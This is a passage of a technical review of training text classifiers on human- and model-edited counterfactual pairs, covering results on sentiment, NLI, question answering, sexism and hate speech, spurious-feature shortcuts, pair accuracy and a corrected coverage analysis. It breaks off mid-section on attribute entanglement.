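Adding the edited reviews to a larger training set avoided the loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. BERT trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews scored 93.2% on ordinary reviews and 88.3% on edited ones. With the 1,700 edited reviews added to its training data, it still scored 93.2% on ordinary reviews, and its score on edited ones rose to 93.9%. Naïve Bayes improved only from 42.8% to 48.4% on edited reviews, because it gives every text the same weight in its word counts and the edited reviews were less than a tenth of its training data.

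Kaushik and colleagues then tested the classifiers on Amazon reviews from six product categories, on Twitter messages and on Yelp reviews. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the classifier trained on pairs beat the control. These test sets did not have equal numbers of positive and negative texts, however, and in their 2020 paper Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison with balanced ones:

| Classifier and test | First test: pairs / control | Balanced test: pairs / control |
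|---|---|---|
| BERT, Amazon | 85.1% / 80.0% | 83.3% / 80.0% |
| BERT, Twitter | 82.9% / 79.3% | 82.8% / 72.6% |
| BERT, Yelp | 89.4% / 85.3% | 86.6% / 84.3% |
| Naïve Bayes, Amazon | 82.6% / 66.9% | 78.6% / 74.3% |
| Naïve Bayes, Twitter | 73.9% / 64.6% | 72.4% / 63.7% |
| Naïve Bayes, Yelp | 89.6% / 77.5% | 86.3% / 82.3% |

On product and business reviews, balancing the labels shrank BERT's gains from four or five points to two or three. Naïve Bayes's gain on Amazon fell from almost 16 points to about four. Much of that original gain probably arose because one of the two classifiers predicted "positive" more readily than the other. On Twitter, BERT's gain grew to ten points, because the control did much worse on the balanced set.

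The classifier trained on pairs still did better in all 12 balanced comparisons, which also included an SVM and a Bi-LSTM. This is the best early evidence for the method because the control is the right size and the test texts are unedited and come from three sources.

### Automatic edits from before prompted language models

The same 2020 experiments also used a cheaper source of edits, *style transfer* programs, which rewrite a text to change a quality such as sentiment while keeping its content. Kaushik and colleagues used four of these programs, published between 2017 and 2020, to reverse the sentiment of the seed reviews, and trained the same four kinds of classifier on the results.

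They write that classifiers trained this way "often" did better out of distribution than the control of equal size, but in their own table the control did better in 40 of 48 combinations of style-transfer program, classifier and test set, including all 16 on Amazon reviews. Six of the eight exceptions were on Twitter. With the worst program, BERT scored 61.8% on Amazon, against 80.0% for the control and 83.3% with human edits. Human edits did better than style transfer in all 48 combinations.

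In the noise experiment from the same paper, adding the output of some programs gave worse results than training on the seed reviews alone. An SVM trained on just the 1,700 seed reviews scored 79.9% on Yelp, and adding the output of three of the four programs lowered this to between 67.8% and 77.4%. For BERT, adding the output of two of the programs lowered the score below the 83.7% it reached with the seed reviews alone.

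These programs are obsolete, and the language models described earlier write much better edits. But the result shows that bad edits can harm a classifier more than the extra data helps it. A team considering automatic edits should therefore compare its classifier with one trained on the seeds alone, as well as with the control of equal size.

### Natural language inference

In NLI, BERT's results depended on which sentence people had edited. The table is from Kaushik and colleagues' first paper:

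| Training examples | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 seeds | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300: seeds and both kinds of edit | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Compared with training on the same number of ordinary examples, training on the edits raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises but only 3.5 on edited hypotheses, and it lowered accuracy by more than four points on ordinary examples. Training on half a million ordinary examples gave higher accuracy than training on the edits when the test used edited hypotheses, but not when it used edited premises.

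Training on one kind of edit also did little to improve accuracy on the other. BERT trained on edited premises correctly classified 66.3% of examples with edited premises but only 50.1% of those with edited hypotheses. High accuracy on edited text therefore depends heavily on training with the same kind of edit, even when the same workers wrote all the edits.

The 20-point gain does provide some evidence about one shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. When an editor changes only the premise, a classifier that uses this shortcut will keep its old answer, which is now wrong. To test how well the shortcut still worked on the data, Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on hypotheses without their premises. After training on 8,300 ordinary examples, it got 60.2% of the ordinary test examples right and 20.5% of those with edited premises. After training on 8,300 seeds and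 edits, its accuracy on ordinary examples fell to 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

The reason is that three of the five versions of each seed share one hypothesis, and each of the three has a different label. The edits therefore removed much of the information that the hypothesis alone gave about the label. This does not show whether BERT did better on NLI examples from another source, which Kaushik and colleagues' first paper did not test.

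Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test with the same edits. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of dataset:

- the 8,300 seeds and edits,
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, for which they drew five different samples,
- the 1,700 seeds alone.

The classifier was trained 20 times on each dataset with different settings, and the median accuracies were compared. The out-of-distribution test was MNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text, while SNLI's all describe scenes.

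RoBERTa did better on MNLI with the edits than with the seeds alone, but no better than with the same number of ordinary examples, so testing against the seeds alone would have made the edits look successful.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits may have improved on the seeds alone by adding variety, as any new examples would. An edited example repeats most of its seed but adds some new wording. The team counted distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 21,500 in the seeds, 42,500 in the seeds and edits together, and 60,200 in the ordinary examples. The edits added less variety per example than ordinary examples did.

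Huang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on sets of difficult examples that target particular weaknesses. On most of these, it did about equally well whether it was trained with edits or with ordinary examples. But on a set that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, it did worse with the edits than with either of the other training datasets, including the seeds alone. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it contains a negation, which often accompanies contradictions in SNLI. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

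Adding edits can therefore make a classifier rely more on a spurious feature. A test on edited premises would not reveal this, since it measures reliance on a different shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues later found an advantage for T5 with several human edits per seed. Almost all of it came from a single test, on word overlap, so their finding is compatible with this result.

### Question answering

Khashabi and colleagues used a better test of edited questions than most, because the test edits came from different people than the training edits. Crowd workers edited the training questions from BoolQ, while the experts who wrote BoolQ's contrast set supplied the 339 edited test questions. Khashabi and colleagues also tested on ordinary BoolQ questions and, for the out-of-distribution test, on 260 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset.

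In the first comparison, every training set had 3,700 questions. The sets ranged from one in which every question was a separate original to one made up of 951 groups, each with up to four versions of one question. Group size made no difference on two of the three tests, which is the near tie mentioned earlier.

In the second comparison, the number of groups stayed at 1,000 while each group grew from one question to four. RoBERTa's accuracy now rose steadily, most clearly on the expert edits and on ordinary BoolQ questions. Adding edited questions to the originals therefore helps, but this comparison does not show that edits have a special benefit, because the training set also grew from 1,000 questions to 4,000.

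Khashabi and colleagues' main result compares training sets of equal cost. With an edit priced at 60% of a new question, RoBERTa did 9% better on the expert edits and 4.5% better on MultiRC when it trained on groups of edits. Elsewhere, they report gains of 3 to 5% at the same price.

But at that price, the same money buys 43% more questions in groups of four. The extra questions probably explain most of the advantage, since the results were nearly tied when the numbers of questions were equal. The MultiRC test is also small, so a gain of 4.5 percentage points would be about 12 questions.

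Khashabi and colleagues describe their results as favorable to edits, while Huang and colleagues cite the same results as a warning. Both readings are fair, because edits were good value if they were cheap, but these experiments show little sign that an edited question improves a classifier more than a new one would.

### Results from 2026

Recent studies use language models to write the edits, but many compare the resulting classifier only with one trained on the seed texts. In the iFlip experiments, for example, Wang and colleagues doubled the training data with edits, while the baseline classifier was trained on the original data alone. The table shows some of their results with OLMo2-7B as the editor. CGG and Causal What-Ifs are two earlier ways of prompting the editor. SHAP is a standard measure of how much each word influenced a prediction.

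| Edits added | Edits of IMDb reviews that changed BERT's prediction | Ordinary IMDb | Human-edited IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9% | 50.1% | 66.9% |
| CGG | 88.5% | 61.4% | 70.8% | 46.3% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0% | 91.9% | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| iFlip, confidence as feedback | 96.4% | 87.9% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| iFlip, SHAP words as feedback | 96.8% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 80.3% |

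On AG News, the best iFlip setting reached 81.8%, a gain of 15 points. It is unknown how much of this gain comes from having twice as many texts. Doubling the number of ordinary reviews improved Kaushik and colleagues' BERT by about three points, but the iFlip baseline was much weaker and may have had more room to improve.

The comparisons between editors are more informative because each editor worked from the same seeds. CGG and Causal What-Ifs changed BERT's prediction almost equally often, yet one lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews by 16 points and the other raised it by 14. The two iFlip settings in the table also had nearly identical success rates, but their scores on human-edited reviews differed by 19 points. The share of edits that change a classifier's prediction is evidently a poor predictor of how useful the edits are for training.

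Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, tried to improve the editor itself. A language model writes several edits of each text, and a program scores them by whether they change the model's own prediction and how little they alter the text. The model then trains to prefer the best edit to the worst. With Gemma3-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, the average accuracies over seven languages were:

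| Training data | SIB200 (sentences by topic) | TAXI1500 (Bible verses by topic) |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| With edits from the improved editor | 93.1% | 77.2% |
| With edits from simple prompting | 91.8% | 75.2% |

The weaker editor, which is the same model without the preference training, lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points (0.8% and 2.2% in relative terms). The better one raised it by 0.6 and 0.4 points. Its accuracy on TAXI1500 fell in four of the seven languages, although Wang and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The scores imply 111 test verses per language, so the average gain on TAXI1500 equals three more correct answers out of 777.

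All these test texts come from the same source as the training texts, so even a much larger gain would not show whether the classifier relied less on spurious features.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reported mixed results for six languages in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (January 2026). They used three language models to write the edits and trained a multilingual version of BERT on them. With training texts in all six languages, accuracy on a translated version of MNLI rose in 14 of 18 combinations of language and editing model, by at most 2.6 points. For Swahili, it fell with all three editing models, by up to 3.8 points. On SIB200, accuracy rose in eight combinations and fell in nine. The SIB200 changes are multiples of 1.01 points, so the test had 99 sentences per language, and many of the changes amount to one or two sentences.

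When the original training texts were only in English, the edits usually lowered accuracy. They raised it in five of 18 combinations on the translated MNLI and three of 18 on SIB200.

Here too, changing the classifier's prediction was a poor sign that an edit would help. The edits changed the prediction for 73 to 92% of the SIB200 sentences but only 34 to 51% of the NLI examples, where they helped more. Wang and colleagues explain that many SIB200 edits changed the prediction without changing the correct topic, which put wrong labels into the training data. In 6.7% of cases, the editor returned the sentence unchanged. Removing these copies, along with edits in the wrong language, improved the results overall, but the amount varied by language.

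### How to read pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a classifier labels both texts correctly. It cannot exceed the accuracy on either text alone, so it looks like a stricter test. Wang and Song examined how much information it adds beyond the two separate accuracies.

Let $a_o$ be the accuracy on the original texts and $a_e$ the accuracy on the edited ones. If errors on the two texts are unrelated, the pair accuracy should be $a_o a_e$. For DeepSeek Flash on the 2,438 film-review pairs, this gives 0.955 × 0.920 = 0.879, and the actual pair accuracy was 0.877. The difference was at most 0.008 across four models, both on these pairs and on pairs from HateCheck, a hate speech test.

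High accuracies partly explain why the differences are so small. In general, pair accuracy equals

$$a_o a_e + \varphi\sqrt{a_o(1-a_o)\,a_e(1-a_e)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between getting the original right and getting the edited version right. At DeepSeek's accuracies, the square root is only 0.056, so even a correlation of 0.5 would change the pair accuracy by less than three points. On HateCheck's label-preserving pairs, which link statements to versions with altered spelling, another model, Hy4 Preview, had a correlation of 0.55. When it missed a hateful statement, it tended to miss the altered version too. Its pair accuracy was still within 0.7 points of the product. Wang and Song therefore recommend comparing pair accuracy with the product, and they found the correlation itself more informative.

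A low pair accuracy is thus not alarming in itself. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both kinds of text will have a pair accuracy of about 81% without any special weakness on pairs. Gains also look larger when measured by pair accuracy. In Román Jaimes's NLI pipeline, accuracy on single texts rose from 81.6% to 90.3%, while pair accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Squaring the single-text accuracies gives 66.6% and 81.5%, so most of the 17.5-point rise in pair accuracy reflects the 8.7-point rise in single-text accuracy.

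Pair accuracy adds more information when a classifier depends heavily on the attributes that a label-changing pair holds fixed. A classifier that predicts sentiment from genre alone gives both reviews in a pair the same label, so it always gets exactly one right. If it is right half the time on each kind of text, the product of its two accuracies is 25%, but its pair accuracy is zero. Wang and Song tested four capable general-purpose models and did not train any of them on pairs for the experiment. Pair accuracy is worth measuring for a weak classifier, such as the SVM that scored 80% on seeds and 51% on edited reviews, because it could be anywhere from 31% to 51%.

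Measuring accuracy separately for each direction of editing can reveal problems that pair accuracy hides. The four models correctly labeled 78 to 90% of the reviews that people had edited from negative to positive, and 94 to 98% of all other texts. All four mislabeled the same 170 texts, 83 of which were negative reviews edited to be positive. The models' explanations mentioned leftover complaints or sarcasm. Some of these edits may not have fully reversed the opinion, so a person should reread them before counting them as the classifier's mistakes.

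## When the edits are too narrow or add new shortcuts

Training on label-changing pairs shifts a classifier's weight toward the features editors changed and away from those they left alone. This works well if the editors change every feature that determines the label, and do so in many different ways. In practice, they leave some robust features untouched, and the classifier learns to discount those features as if they were spurious. Editors also repeat certain edits, such as adding "not" whenever they need a contradiction, and the classifier can learn these patterns as new shortcuts.

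### Robust features that no edit touches

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. Three hypotheses go with it:

| Use | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Training, seed | The two children near the lady are eating something. | Entailment |
| Training, edited | The two children near the lady are drinking something. | Contradiction |
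| Test | The three children near the lady are eating something. | Contradiction |

In the training pair, "two" appears once with each label, so a classifier that counts words gives it no weight, just as it gives none to "horror" in a pair of reviews. It puts all the weight on "eating" and "drinking". The test hypothesis contains "eating", so the classifier wrongly labels it an entailment. Ordinary training data would include some hypotheses with a wrong number, and a classifier could have learned from them to check the number.

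Other pairs could prevent this mistake by changing numbers. The important property is therefore *edit coverage*, the share of robust features that the edits change across the whole set of pairs.

### How low coverage must be to do harm

In the linear model used earlier, suppose the editors change one group of robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leave the rest, $x_{r2}$, unchanged. The average $\mu_r$ of all the robust features has squared length 1. Let $a$ be the edited group's share of this squared length, so that $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 = a$ and $\|\mu_{r2}\|^2 = 1-a$. Then $a$ measures edit coverage, with more weight on more informative features.

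Each edit reverses the label and moves only $x_{r1}$ to the other class. Within each label, $x_{r2}$ then averages zero, as the spurious features do after clean edits, so least squares gives $x_{r2}$ and the spurious features zero weight. The edited features get the weights $\mu_{r1}/(1+a)$. If $a = 1$, these weights equal the earlier ideal solution, $\mu_r/2$.

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the ideal classifier's score, on test texts whose spurious features have no link to the label. Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

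$$\frac{E[(\mu_r^\top x_r)^2]}{4} + \frac{E[(\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1})^2]}{(1+a)^2} - \frac{E[(\mu_r^\top x_r)(\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1})]}{1+a}$$

$$= \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

Without pairs, the error is 1/6. Training on pairs is therefore worse than training without them when $a$ is below 1/2.

Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767 instead, because of a slip in the third term. Since $\mu_r^\top x_r$ is the sum of $\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1}$ and $\mu_{r2}^\top x_{r2}$, the expectation in that term has two parts:

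$$E[(\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1})^2] = a + a^2, \qquad E[(\mu_{r2}^\top x_{r2})(\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1})] = a(1-a).$$

Their appendix leaves out the second part, the covariance between unedited and edited robust features. This covariance isn't zero, because both groups of features depend on the label and tend to be high in positive texts and low in negative ones. Without it, the third term comes to $a$ instead of $2a/(1+a)$. The missing part is zero at $a=0$ and $a=1$, so their formula is wrong only between those values.

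A direct calculation at $a = 0.6$ confirms the correction. The edited features get a weight of $0.625\mu_{r1}$ instead of the ideal $0.5\mu_{r1}$, and the unedited ones get zero instead of $0.5\mu_{r2}$. The random variation in the features contributes $0.125^2 \times 0.6 + 0.5^2 \times 0.4 = 0.109$ to the error, and their averages contribute $(-0.125 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4)^2 = 0.016$. The total, 0.125, is less than the 0.167 without pairs, so pairs help. The uncorrected formula gives 0.275 and would predict harm.

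Accuracy crosses over at the same point:

| Training | Error | Accuracy when spurious features have no link to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Without pairs | 0.167 | 76% |
| Pairs, $a = 0.25$ | 0.300 | 69% |
| Pairs, $a = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 76% |
| Pairs, $a = 0.75$ | 0.071 | 81% |
| Pairs, $a = 1$ | 0 | 84% |

We can still conclude that pairs covering too few of the robust features can make a classifier worse than using no pairs at all. But the figure of one half isn't a rule for practice, because it assumes that the robust and spurious features are equally informative in training, and nobody can measure $a$ for real text.

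### Training on one kind of edit

RoBERTa's loss of accuracy after training only on insertions, mentioned earlier, was one result of a larger experiment by Joshi and He. They sorted the human edits of SNLI into six kinds: replacing a single word ("swimming" with "running"), replacing a short phrase ("saw" with "had just met"), inserting words, deleting words, changing a number, and changing a negation. They then built a training set of 700 pairs from each of the three largest groups, and a control set with the same number of ordinary examples.

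| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Pairs, word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Pairs, words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Pairs, phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

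Each column shows results on one kind of edit. Classifiers trained on pairs with replaced words did worse than those trained on ordinary examples on every other kind of edit, and classifiers trained on pairs with insertions did worse on all but deletions. Those trained on pairs with replaced phrases did better than these two groups, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence. Overall, classifiers trained on pairs did worse than those trained on ordinary examples in 11 of the 15 tests on a kind of edit missing from their training data.

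However, much of this depends on the control. All five of its runs used the same 1,400 examples, which turned out to be a favorable sample. When Joshi and He drew five different samples of every training set, the control's average fell on all six tests. Models trained on the pairs then scored below the control in only 4 of the 15 comparisons, all of them with insertion pairs. Models trained on insertion pairs still scored 71.1% on replaced words, against 75.1% for the control, and 57.8% on negation, against 66.8%, though the negation test has only 80 examples.

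Joshi and He write that most of their findings hold across samples. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar edits does, but their evidence that a narrow set of edits is worse than none rests on insertions. A plausible reason is that an inserted word often adds a detail that the premise doesn't support, as when "the man" becomes "the tall man". A classifier could learn to treat added detail as a sign against entailment without comparing the rest of the two sentences.

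Their results on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions were milder. Only 683 of the 9,427 training questions came from the edited data for one kind of edit. The edits helped in 10 of 12 tests on unfamiliar edits. In the other two, training on pairs that changed a negation lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on replaced words and 2.2 points on replaced phrases.

The large share of ordinary questions probably limited the damage. Joshi and He repeated the SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edited. The model trained on insertion pairs now scored 80.4% on replaced words, slightly above the control's 79.9%, and equaled the control on negation. The largest loss in any of the 15 tests on unfamiliar edits was 1.5 points. The gains on familiar edits also shrank, to between one and four points.

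### When low coverage limits transfer

A real set of pairs contains many kinds of edit. Joshi and He used MNLI to test whether these together cover enough to help on data from another source. They began with 700 insertion pairs and added one kind of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose as they added more kinds, and with every kind included, training on the pairs gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary examples.

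Pairs kept that advantage only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary examples did better, by a widening margin. On questions, pairs and ordinary examples did about equally well at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions made the classifier worse on MultiRC, the out-of-distribution test.

Joshi and He's explanation is that every new ordinary example can add a robust feature that the classifier hasn't been trained on, while later edits often repeat the same kinds of change as earlier ones. This would also explain Huang and colleagues' finding that training on 8,300 seeds and edits was no better than training on 8,300 ordinary examples.

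The choice of classifier matters as well:

| Training data | BERT on MNLI | RoBERTa on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 59.7% | 73.8% |
| Seeds and edits | 60.2% | 70.0% |

BERT's half-point gain is within the variation between runs, but RoBERTa lost almost four points. RoBERTa was pretrained on much more text than BERT, and Joshi and He suggest that it can already learn robust features from a few ordinary examples. The pairs would then add little and could still narrow the set of features it relies on. If this is right, pairs this narrow should be even less useful for today's larger models.

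### How editing habits become correlations

Many of the correlations in NLI datasets began as shortcuts that crowd workers took to write hypotheses quickly. Román Jaimes traces the suspicious phrases in SNLI to three of them:

- To write a contradiction, deny the premise. "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool".
- To write an entailment, make the premise vaguer. A dog running in a field becomes "An animal is outside".
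- To write a neutral hypothesis, guess at a purpose. Someone doing tricks on a dirt bike is "practicing for BMX".

People who edit hypotheses face the same task and can take the same shortcuts. Suppose they turn 1,000 entailments into contradictions, 200 of them by inserting "not". The pairs then contain 200 contradictions with "not" and no entailments with it, because the word doesn't appear in the original hypotheses. Pairing removes the link between a label and the words that editors leave alone, but the words they insert can still predict the label.

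This happened with the human edits of SNLI. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up a larger share of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis after editing than before. They then tested RoBERTa on two sets of examples in which a negation word doesn't mean a contradiction:

| Training data | Stress test with an added negation | MNLI examples with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 57.5% | 63.3% |
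| Seeds and edits | 49.6% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell by nearly eight points on both tests. Individual runs varied by several points, but Huang and colleagues also measured a loss using the same appended phrase as the stress test, so two teams have now found this effect.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and word overlap. Among examples where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, entailments made up a larger share after editing, probably because the easiest way to make a hypothesis follow from a premise is to reuse the premise's words. It is unknown whether this harmed the classifier. RoBERTa scored below 10% on the HANS examples with high overlap but no entailment, with either kind of training data, so there was almost no room for a further drop.

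Language models also tend to repeat certain kinds of edits. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 with an instruction and a few demonstrations to edit about 9,500 MNLI examples. About 15% of its edits changed a negation. Adding the edited examples to the training data lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%. The problem persists with newer models. In a January 2026 study of six languages, Wang and colleagues list negation among four recurring faults in model edits.

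In film reviews, it is harder to distinguish editors' bad habits from good edits. Dixit and colleagues found that many words in the human-edited IMDb reviews were strongly tied to one label, which they count as bias. It is bias by the standard of a competency problem, but some of these words must be ones like "great", which editors insert because they express an opinion. Counting word–label links can't separate those from words that merely reflect an editor's taste.

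### Identity words in sexism and hate speech

The same ambiguity has worse consequences when the edited words name groups of people. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied human edits for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. One sexist text reads "Females should not commentate on sport", and its harmless version replaces "Females" with "AI", so "Females" is the only word that distinguishes the sexist text from the harmless one.

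By their count, 79% of the edits for sexism changed a gender word. The edits for hate speech were more varied, with 55% changing an emotional word such as "love" or "hate" and 23% changing a word that names a group.

They trained BERT on ordinary texts alone and on sets of the same size in which edited texts replaced some of the ordinary ones. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights both labels equally. A perfect score is 1.

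| Task | Same source: ordinary / with edits | Different source: ordinary / with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

This loss on the training source and gain elsewhere is the pattern one would hope for. To see what had changed, Sen and colleagues looked at the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. When it was trained without the edited examples, these included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. With the edited examples, more of them were opinion words, gender words and slurs, which they counted as genuine signs of what the classifier should detect.

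That is fair for opinion words, but a gender word isn't sexist in itself, and most people who write "women" or "females" aren't attacking anyone. All the sexism edits turned sexist texts into harmless ones, often by removing the gender word. These edited texts replaced half of the ordinary harmless texts in the training set, which left fewer examples of gender words in harmless use.

A follow-up paper, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), tested the classifiers on tweets from a different source that all contained gender or identity words. For sexism, BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless tweets when trained on ordinary texts and 37% when trained with edits. But training with edits also reduced the share of sexist tweets it missed from 64% to 33%.

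The trade-off is worthwhile on that test, which has about as many sexist tweets as harmless ones, but it may not be on a platform where sexist posts are rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 posts with gender words are sexist, the classifier trained with edits would catch about 16 more of them and wrongly flag about 200 more harmless posts. Some of the increase may not be specific to gender words, because a classifier that had become more likely to label any post sexist would show the same pattern.

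Hate speech detection was one clear exception. On HateCheck, a test suite with many harmless mentions of minorities, BERT's false alarm rate fell from 24% to 8% when its training data included edits. It correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Sen and colleagues attribute this to the many edits that changed emotional words, which gave the classifier examples of group names in both friendly and hostile sentences.

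Their comparison of edit types supports this. In both tasks, training only on edits to gender or identity words gave the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, an equal mix of these and other edits reduced false alarms without lowering F1. For sexism, the choice depends on which mistakes matter more, because training on gender-word edits caused the most false alarms but had also given the best F1 on data from a different source in the 2021 study.

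### Remedies for narrow edits

The most direct remedy is to make editors vary their changes. Dixit and colleagues' method, CORE, searches a large collection for sentences that resemble the seed but would have a different label. GPT-3 then edits the seed using words from those sentences. For the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 alone wrote "My taxes are not $135". When the search found a sentence about a computer that someone will "probably never use", GPT-3 wrote that the taxes "are probably over $135".

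This halved the share of edits that changed a negation, to about 7%. The table shows the effect on DeBERTa, a successor of BERT and RoBERTa, when Dixit and colleagues added about 9,000 examples to the whole of MNLI:

| Added to the training data | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3 edits | 64.4% | 82.7% |
| CORE edits | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| New examples with human supervision | 70.9% | 84.9% |

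The two kinds of edit differ by eight points on HANS, which is good evidence that the variety of edits matters. The advantage over new examples is smaller and doesn't extend to SNLI. The quality of the search also matters, since accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5% when a simple keyword search replaced it.

On sentiment, classifiers trained on CORE's edits did better than those trained on human edits of the same reviews on all three out-of-distribution tests, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Training on the human edits worked better for test reviews that people had edited. In both tasks, about 40% of CORE's edits had the wrong label, so the method might do better still with a reliable check on labels.

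Retrieved sentences also affect how people edit. When Dixit and colleagues showed them to crowd workers editing 200 MNLI examples, the workers' edits shared much less wording with the original examples than those of workers who got no help. But the edits were also much larger, and nobody trained a classifier on them, so it is unknown whether this kind of variety is useful.

Another approach is to allow larger edits. Howard and colleagues compared their loose rewrites with antonym substitution in training sets of equal size, each with 2,203 edited sentences. The loose rewrites gave higher accuracy on all three tests from other sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Their advantage over training on ordinary sentences alone was at most 0.9 points on Twitter and Yelp and about 1.5 points on Amazon reviews.

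Loosening the edits helped only up to a point. When Howard and colleagues generated several rewrites of each sentence, training on those closest to the original gave slightly better results on Amazon and Twitter than training on those furthest from it. Removing the requirement to keep the original's main concepts lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Raising the number of rewrites from about 4,700 to 7,500 did not help on Amazon reviews. In a sample of 50 rewrites from their tighter method, only about half had changed the sentiment, so these results may understate what loose edits can do.

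Combining editors could also add variety, since each edits differently. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) tested a mixture of human edits and edits from three language models. The mixture gave the best results across other sources for sexism, while human edits alone were best for hate speech. Labels were again a problem. Two of the researchers checked 600 of the automatic edits and found that 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not changed the label. One such edit turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing". ChatGPT was the best of the three models, but it still failed to change the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits.

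Mixing edits from different sources doesn't remove a habit that all the editors share. Editors often make a harmless text hateful by adding a group's name, and these edits were easier for the classifier to learn. Sen and colleagues warn that such edits strengthen the link between identity words and hate.

Editors can avoid a shortcut they already know about. Román Jaimes, for example, had a model edit only the premises so that it couldn't add "not" to a hypothesis, though its edits could still introduce repeated patterns in the premises.

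The simplest precaution is to limit the share of edits in the training data. In the 2021 study by Sen and colleagues, a linear classifier did better on texts from other sources as edits replaced more of the ordinary texts, until there were equal parts of each, and then did worse. Joshi and He's experiment with 10% edits suggests that a team with plenty of ordinary data and only a few kinds of edit should use a much smaller share.

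## When the target attribute cannot be changed alone

Suppose a company wants a classifier that separates polite requests from rude ones. An editor turns "Send me the file" into "Could you please send me the file when you have a moment?" The new version is polite, but it is also three times as long, so a classifier can get the pair right by counting words.

Politeness and length are *entangled*, meaning that changing one tends to change the other. Some leakage is a mistake that a more careful editor would avoid, such as changing a film's genre along with the review's verdict. Entanglement is harder to avoid because being polite usually takes extra words, whoever does the editing.

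### The limit on what training can recover

Requests can combine the two attributes in four ways:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Send me the file. | Send me the file now because I am sick of asking you. |
| Polite | Please send the file. | Could you please send me the file when you have a moment? |

Suppose every training text, original or edited, is either short and rude or long and polite. A classifier that detects politeness and one that counts words would then give the same answer on every training text.

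A second company might want to detect long requests and collect exactly the same texts. Its labels would also be the same, apart from their names, so the same training procedure would produce the same classifier for both companies. That classifier would have to be wrong for one of them on "Please send the file."

If two attributes change together in every pair and also go together in the seed data, no training objective can distinguish the intended attribute from the other. A network may still favor one, perhaps because length is easier to represent, but that preference comes from the network and not from the data. More pairs of the same kind don't help, but a labeled text that breaks the pattern does, because the two attributes predict different labels for it.

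Seed data usually contain some such texts, since people do write short polite requests. In practice, then, the problem is mostly one of degree.

### How much harm partial leakage does

Joshi and He use a linear model in which an edit shifts the robust features and may also shift the spurious ones. They analyze only edits that leave the spurious features unchanged, but the model extends easily to edits that change both.

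Let each edit reverse the label, move the robust features all the way to the other class, and move the spurious features a fraction $r$ of the way. A clean edit has $r = 0$. As before, every feature has variance 1, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1.

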